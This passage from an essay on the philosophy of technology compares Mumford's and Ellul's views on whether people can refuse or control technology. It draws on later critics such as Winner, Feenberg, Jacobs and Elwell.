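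Ellul might add that natural childbirth is itself a technique. The French obstetrician Fernand Lamaze developed his version in the early 1950s from a Soviet method of trained breathing and relaxation, and mothers learned it in classes. Even so, a woman who picks a method and stays awake to use it has more say in the birth than one whose doctor sedates her by default.

Mumford's advice on cities has lasted best. He wrote that cars were destroying cities, which could cope only by making fuller use of "a more efficient human agent: the walker". Copenhagen had closed its main shopping street to cars in 1962, although many shopkeepers expected to lose trade, and it later added many more car-free streets. Ellul could object that if walking wins because it is the more efficient method, the city has made no real choice, and the result is another case of automatism. But walking is more efficient only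 for certain purposes, such as moving a crowd along a narrow street. A commuter with twenty miles to travel would judge efficiency differently, so the city still had to decide whose journey mattered more.

### Walking out

Mumford ends *The Pentagon of Power* by telling readers who have thrown off the myth of the machine that the gates of the technocratic prison will open automatically "as soon as we choose to walk out". The reviewer in The New York Review of Books found this unconvincing even as rhetoric, and complained that Mumford offered a critique and a warning but no alternative, and no means of moving from one way of life to another except something like a mass religious conversion. The reviewer also suggested that Mumford's ideal of satisfying work in beautiful surroundings might mean no more than "I would like to live somewhere in Tuscany ..."

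The joke raises the question of who can afford to leave. Thoreau built his cabin on land that belonged to his friend Ralph Waldo Emerson, had no children to feed, and went home after two years, while most people have rent to pay. Swer reports two further objections. Rosalind Williams, a historian of technology, granted that the myths behind authoritarian systems may be empty but replied that the systems themselves are real. Robert Casillo asked how anyone could physically withdraw from the megamachine when there is nowhere left without it.

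Loeb thinks leaving has become harder since Mumford's time because, in digital life, the bribe has turned into blackmail. People join for something good, then stay because they fear losing it. Facebook gave its early users a pleasant new way to keep up with friends, but once those friends arranged everything there, anyone who left missed the invitations. Loeb cites Laura Portwood-Stacer's study of people who abstained from Facebook, in which she describes abstention as a privilege not everyone has. He adds that people who swap one platform for another are still choosing from what the megamachine offers.

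By that last standard hardly any refusal could count, since even a handwritten letter goes through a postal service. "Blackmail" is also a strong word for pressure that comes partly from friends who mean no harm. But Loeb describes a real mechanism, which resembles Ellul's dilemma more than Mumford's bribe. Everyone may dislike a service yet keep using it because anyone who left alone would lose out. This is a serious problem for the line about the prison gates, because a person can see through the myth completely and still need an account with the service.

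### Refusing in company

In private, Mumford was less hopeful than his closing sentence suggests. Pièces et main d'œuvre prints part of a letter to the Italian architect Bruno Zevi in which he says that every revolution since 1789 has failed, and that the only constructive course is to withdraw for a time in order to rebuild the human foundations of culture. He admits that he lacks the courage to tell people what he really thinks of their prospects, barring something close to a miracle. Gouilleux adds that Mumford expected this rebuilding to take five centuries. He had reason to be cautious. Loeb notes that in 1959 Mumford called *Technics and Civilization* something of a museum piece, and said he had mistakenly assumed in 1934 that faith in the machine was weakening.

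Swer defends withdrawal as a first step because reformers who still think mechanically would only rebuild the same system. People have to step back and form a different idea of how to live before they can build anything better. Swer also cites Michael Zuckerman, who argued that Mumford avoided direct confrontation because the megamachine would win any fight on its own ground. Both points help explain why Mumford chose withdrawal, but neither addresses the person who withdraws alone and loses his job.

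The best reply for Mumford is that people can withdraw together. Amish congregations in North America decide as groups which technologies to allow. Most forbid their members to own cars or connect their homes to the public grid, but many let them ride in other people's cars and run workshop tools on compressed air. There were about 400,000 Amish in 2024, roughly twice as many as twenty years earlier, and they sell furniture and food in the same markets as everyone else. Their example shows that a partial refusal can survive competition and that people don't have to be rich to attempt it. A farmer who gives up the car doesn't fall behind his Amish neighbours, because they have given it up too. The Ten Hours Act protected mill owners in the same way, by binding their competitors too.

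The arrangement has drawbacks that Mumford might not have accepted. Amish children usually leave school after the eighth grade, and relatives may refuse to eat with baptised members who break the rules. This gives a small group a lot of power over a person, and again shows that small-scale production and personal autonomy don't always go together.

Larger and looser communities can also refuse particular technologies. In 1958 New York closed Washington Square Park to cars after a campaign that Mumford had supported. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books dismissed local campaigns as scratches on the thick skin of Leviathan, but conceded that Mumford's readers might save some redwoods and help stop supersonic planes. Four months after the review, Congress cut off funds for the American supersonic plane.

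None of these refusals had to be maintained against an armed rival. Mumford wrote that a constant threat of war is the surest way to hold the parts of the megamachine together. A city can close a street without asking its neighbours, but a government that gives up its missiles has to consider which other governments will keep theirs. Mumford's 1964 remedies do not address that case, where one country's change of mind would do little without an agreement between governments.

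## How later scholars have paired the two

Many English-speaking readers first encountered Ellul through the 1964 translation of *The Technological Society*, whose foreword compared him to Mumford. The foreword's author, the American sociologist Robert Merton, called the book more analytical than Mumford's work on technics and said that Ellul used historical evidence more sparingly and with less assurance.

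The first judgement is easy to confirm. Ellul breaks his case into definitions, conditions and laws that a reader can test one at a time, while Mumford prefers to describe a pyramid or a monastery clock and generalize from it. The second fits Ellul's account of earlier societies. He thought the Greeks deliberately held technique back because they valued moderation and distrusted brute force, and that medieval Christians restrained it by asking whether each new method was righteous.

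In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) sets Mumford against Ellul on whether Greek and Christian ideals held back invention. Mumford credited the Greeks with a good deal of inventive engineering and traced the industrial revolution back to the Middle Ages. Winner agrees with Ellul that these ideals gave inventors little encouragement, but thinks Ellul goes too far in supposing that the ideals stopped them. Plato complained about harbours and docks, but Athens had already built them. When people did suppress a machine, their reasons were often more mundane. In 1578, for example, the council of Nuremberg destroyed a craftsman's lathe because he had arranged to sell it to a goldsmith.

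*The post-industrial prophets* (Kuhns, 1971) surveys writers on technology, including Mumford, Ellul, Marshall McLuhan and Buckminster Fuller. Winner went further and tried to work out what such writers had in common.

### Winner's single tradition

Winner uses "autonomous technology" as a label for many writers' views and says he takes it most directly from Ellul. He finds the phrase strange because autonomy is a moral and political idea. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself rather than laws imposed from outside. Calling technology autonomous therefore means that no outside law governs it, most obviously human will. Ellul accepts the consequence that people lose whatever autonomy technique gains.

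Describing technology as autonomous can give people an excuse for what they do. Winner's example is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who partly blamed runaway technology for the crimes of the Nazi state. Winner rejects the defence, but he is struck by how willingly Speer's audience accepted it. Mumford gives a man like Speer less of an excuse, since he blames people's greed, pride and hunger for power.

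Winner traces his interest in the subject to Berkeley in December 1964, when the student activist Mario Savio urged a crowd to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. Savio was describing the university as a machine made of people who could refuse to work, so his image was much closer to Mumford's megamachine than to Ellul's technique.

Winner nevertheless places *The Myth of the Machine* and *The Technological Society* in one tradition, along with books by Oswald Spengler, Herbert Marcuse and others. He grants that these writers differ but sets the differences aside. In his reading, they all think political theorists should ask what governs as well as who governs. On this view, people still hold office, but they follow the technical system's requirements so closely that their own choices hardly matter.

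This fits Ellul well, and also Mumford's 1964 essay, which puts authority in the system itself. It fits *The Pentagon of Power* less well, because there Mumford finds a modern king and priests who govern.

Winner also argues that neither man denies human freedom. Both think people could direct technology but have stopped doing so, and the practical result is much the same as if they could not. He finds a similar tension in the economists and historians who welcomed industrial growth but, unlike Ellul and Mumford, did not notice the problem. They described growth as irreversible and inevitable, then praised modern people for their wide range of choices.

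### What Winner thinks each man got wrong

Winner groups Mumford and Ellul together but attributes to them different explanations of how technology got out of hand. He lists Mumford among the writers who blame a flaw in human character. In this account, the craving for power is as old as Egypt, Francis Bacon revived it in modern life, and the belief that humans are basically tool-making animals now protects it from criticism. Mumford answered that belief with evidence from ritual and symbolism, which he thought people had developed long before they took much interest in tools.

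Winner doubts that relics and cave paintings can show anything so definite about human nature. He also points out that many peoples have lived without any urge towards unlimited technology. This is a serious difficulty for Mumford, because a flaw that all people share can't explain why only some of them built megamachines. But Mumford's explanation also relied on kingship, writing and organised religion, which did not exist everywhere.

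Winner is less fair when he says that Mumford basically saw choosing large-scale over small-scale technology as choosing evil over good. Mumford objected more to the terms of what he called a bribe than to the goods it offered.

Winner says that calling Ellul a technological determinist is, strictly speaking, a mistake. A strict determinist thinks technology has shaped society since civilisation began, whereas Ellul thinks it became the main influence only in the last two or three centuries, and he blames a set of historical conditions for this. Ellul says that people today are not more determined than their ancestors, only "differently determined".

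Winner finds an ironic determinism in Ellul. An engineer improves a pump and a clerk improves a filing system, each freely and for their own reasons, but all the improvements together grow in a way that nobody chose. Ellul's claim is about this combined growth, so he can still hold it while admitting that governments decide which research to fund and that any single technique may reach a limit.

The argument depends on treating the total as a thing with its own behaviour, a respectable and common assumption in sociology that Winner traces to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. But a total can have its own behaviour and still respond to what people do. For example, traffic jams form although no driver wants one, and a city can still reduce them by charging drivers to enter the centre.

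Winner also objects that Ellul treats science and technique as identical and writes as if discoveries accumulated steadily, whereas historians of science have found long disputes and sudden changes of direction. In Winner's view, Ellul also makes technique explain far too much, including war and totalitarianism. Winner finds it odd that a man so wary of mechanism "should have produced so mechanical a theory."

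Winner disputes one prediction made by both Mumford and Ellul, who each cited electricity supply as a case of growing concentration. Ellul argued that separate networks are joined together because they are expensive to run, and that eventually only the state can coordinate all the big systems. Winner replies that the organisations running very large systems would have the motive and the power to resist that last step. They seek subsidies, contracts and favourable laws from the state but keep control of their own affairs. If he is right, power spreads out among a number of giant organisations. These would be hard to control through elections, but they would not form a megamachine in Mumford's sense, because nobody would command the whole.

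### Taking things apart to see what they do

Winner finds both men's remedies weak. He is unconvinced by Mumford's hopes for small-scale craft because the world that gave the crafts their meaning is gone, and adding a few workshops would change the present system only superficially. He thinks Ellul's call for individual defiance offers something, but very little given the size of the problem.

Winner's own proposal is epistemological Luddism, his term for disconnecting a technology to learn what it does. A group might agree to give up cars, television or the telephone for a time, record what they missed, and then decide whether to take the technology back and on what terms. He also suggests that people could decline to repair some large systems as they break down.

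If people agree in advance, no one has to quit alone, which was the main difficulty with Mumford's advice to walk out. The suggestion about repairs is much riskier, since the people who depend on a failing water system may not have agreed to the experiment. More importantly, the proposal assumes that a group can study a technique, reject it and act on that decision. Winner sides with Mumford on this point, although he takes his main concept from Ellul.

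Winner moved further in that direction with his essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), which opens with Mumford's distinction between authoritarian and democratic technics. He asks how a particular machine or structure can have political effects, and gives two answers. Sometimes people choose a design that settles a dispute in their favour. His famous example is Robert Moses, the New York planner, who was said to have built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep out buses and the poor and black passengers who rode them. In other cases, a technology requires a certain kind of authority however people arrange it, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command.

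In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges undermined the bridge story by pointing out that the parkways were closed to buses anyway. But the distinction doesn't depend on that example, and it improves on Mumford's. Mumford separated technologies mainly by their scale and by who directs the work, so he had little to say about small, simple objects that shut people out, such as town hall steps that keep out anyone in a wheelchair. The steps would be hard for Ellul to explain because a ramp lets more people in and builders have known how to make one for thousands of years, yet many towns added ramps only after disabled people campaigned for them.

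### One nature or two

The American anarchist David Watson drew on both men in a single argument. The title of *Against the Megamachine* uses Mumford's word, but Watson's view of technology as a system, and therefore as an autonomous power, is closer to Ellul's. He argues that although a painter, a farmer sowing seed and a technician testing metal for a nuclear device all follow a procedure, their activities are not the same, and he quotes Ellul in support.

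The quotation fits Ellul's distinction between technical operations and the technical phenomenon, but it fits his monism less well. Mumford would have been the better authority, since he thought it mattered a great deal whether the person doing the work also controlled it.

Carl Mitcham, an American philosopher, paired the two in a more academic way in *Thinking through Technology* (1994). He divided the philosophy of technology into an engineering tradition, whose writers explain technology from the inside and tend to see the rest of life in technological terms, and a humanities tradition, whose writers judge technology from outside. He put Mumford and Ellul in the second, with Martin Heidegger and José Ortega y Gasset. This is reasonable even for Mumford, who once wanted to be an electrical engineer, because he measures machines against art, ritual and personal growth. But Mitcham groups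 writers by the standpoint from which they judge technology, not by whether they think anyone can change it.

In *Questioning Technology* (1999), Andrew Feenberg accuses Ellul, Heidegger and others of essentialism, or treating technology as if it had one fixed nature whatever people do with it. One of his counterexamples is Minitel, the French network of home terminals from the 1980s. The telephone authority wanted it to give people information such as directory listings, but users took to sending each other messages, which the planners had not intended.

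The charge fits Ellul fairly well. He dates technique to the eighteenth century, so he does not quite treat it as a timeless essence, but he allows it only one character once it exists. Minitel is awkward for his account because users who wanted company changed how it was used, and sending flirtatious messages to strangers does not obviously increase efficiency.

The charge mostly fails against Mumford, since he says there are two kinds of technics with opposite effects. It partly applies to his account of the megamachine, which has much the same parts in ancient Egypt as in Cold War Washington. He leaves people free to choose between the two kinds but says little about reforming the authoritarian kind from within.

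### Pairings since 2015

In *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, the philosophers Hanks and Hanks (2015) begin with Bill Gates's worry about superintelligent machines and turn to Ellul for help with it. To support Ellul's claim that technical progress works like a ratchet, they cite Mumford's 1934 observation that technologies tend to disappear only when something that does more, or works better, replaces them.

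Their main example is Japan, whose rulers suppressed firearms to protect the samurai order and took them up again in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers seemed threatening. They conclude that people can reverse a particular technology but that the general tendency prevails. However, Japan's rulers held back an efficient weapon for as long as no armed rival was pressing them, so the example supports Ellul's dilemma about competition better than it supports a ratchet. They also quote Mumford's early work, which predates his case for refusal.

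Another of their examples fits Winner's account better than Mumford's or Ellul's. In 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the owner of a nuclear power plant would have to pay after an accident. Hanks and Hanks argue that the industry needed this change in the law because insuring against the full cost would have been prohibitively expensive. The state did not take over the plants, and nuclear power did not spread by its efficiency alone.

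In an essay reprinted in the Ellul Forum (2021), Alan Jacobs credits Ellul and McLuhan with starting to describe the technological society, and later writers such as Ivan Illich and Ursula Franklin with turning the description into a critique. These later writers ask people to choose tools that serve human purposes over tools that manage their users, rather than to give up technology. Mumford's 1964 advice has the same structure, but he used different names for the two kinds of technics.

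Jacobs thinks the critique is correct but admits that it has done nothing to slow the trend. He blames this partly on its reliance on books, which few people read, and partly on people's preference for whatever saves effort and helps them fit in with their friends. This explanation is more modest than Ellul's laws or Mumford's ancient compulsions, and it accounts for much everyday behaviour.

In *Technique and Control* (2026), Elwell interprets Ellul using the ideas of the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued that goal-directed calculation was displacing custom, feeling and moral values as a motive for action. Elwell calls Ellul the only modern sociologist to have analysed physical technology, organisation and mindset together. Mumford was not a sociologist, but his concept of the megamachine also combines all three.

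The Weberian reading also brings Ellul's chronology closer to Mumford's. Elwell says the growth of large, centralised organisations has been accelerating since the dawn of civilisation and has been rapid since about 1500. Mumford could have agreed with most of that, but such a continuous trend leaves out the sharp break with the past that Ellul insisted on.

### The believer and the determinist

Elwell says that academics often accuse Ellul of technological determinism. Scholars usually contrast him with Mumford, who believed in choice. Annie Gouilleux, Mumford's translator, drew the same contrast for French anti-industrial readers.

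Whether the contrast is accurate depends partly on what "determinist" means. Ellul isn't a determinist in Winner's strict sense. But Hanks and Hanks use the word to mean that technology supplies the guiding values for every other part of life, and by that definition Ellul plainly thinks modern society is determined. Mumford comes close to the same view in 1964, when he describes the magnificent bribe.

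The contrast is almost reversed for the distant past. Ellul credits the Greeks with a degree of control over their tools that few writers have credited to any society, while Mumford thought ancient rulers were already driven by the modern obsession.

The contrast is most accurate about the present and small decisions. Their views on changing the whole society are surprisingly close. Mumford wrote that mankind would need "something like a spontaneous religious conversion", and Ellul listed a widespread awakening and an act of God among the exceptions to his forecast. But Mumford backed the Washington Square Park campaign without waiting for a general conversion. On Ellul's account, the campaigners had won a quieter park but left the technical system unchanged.
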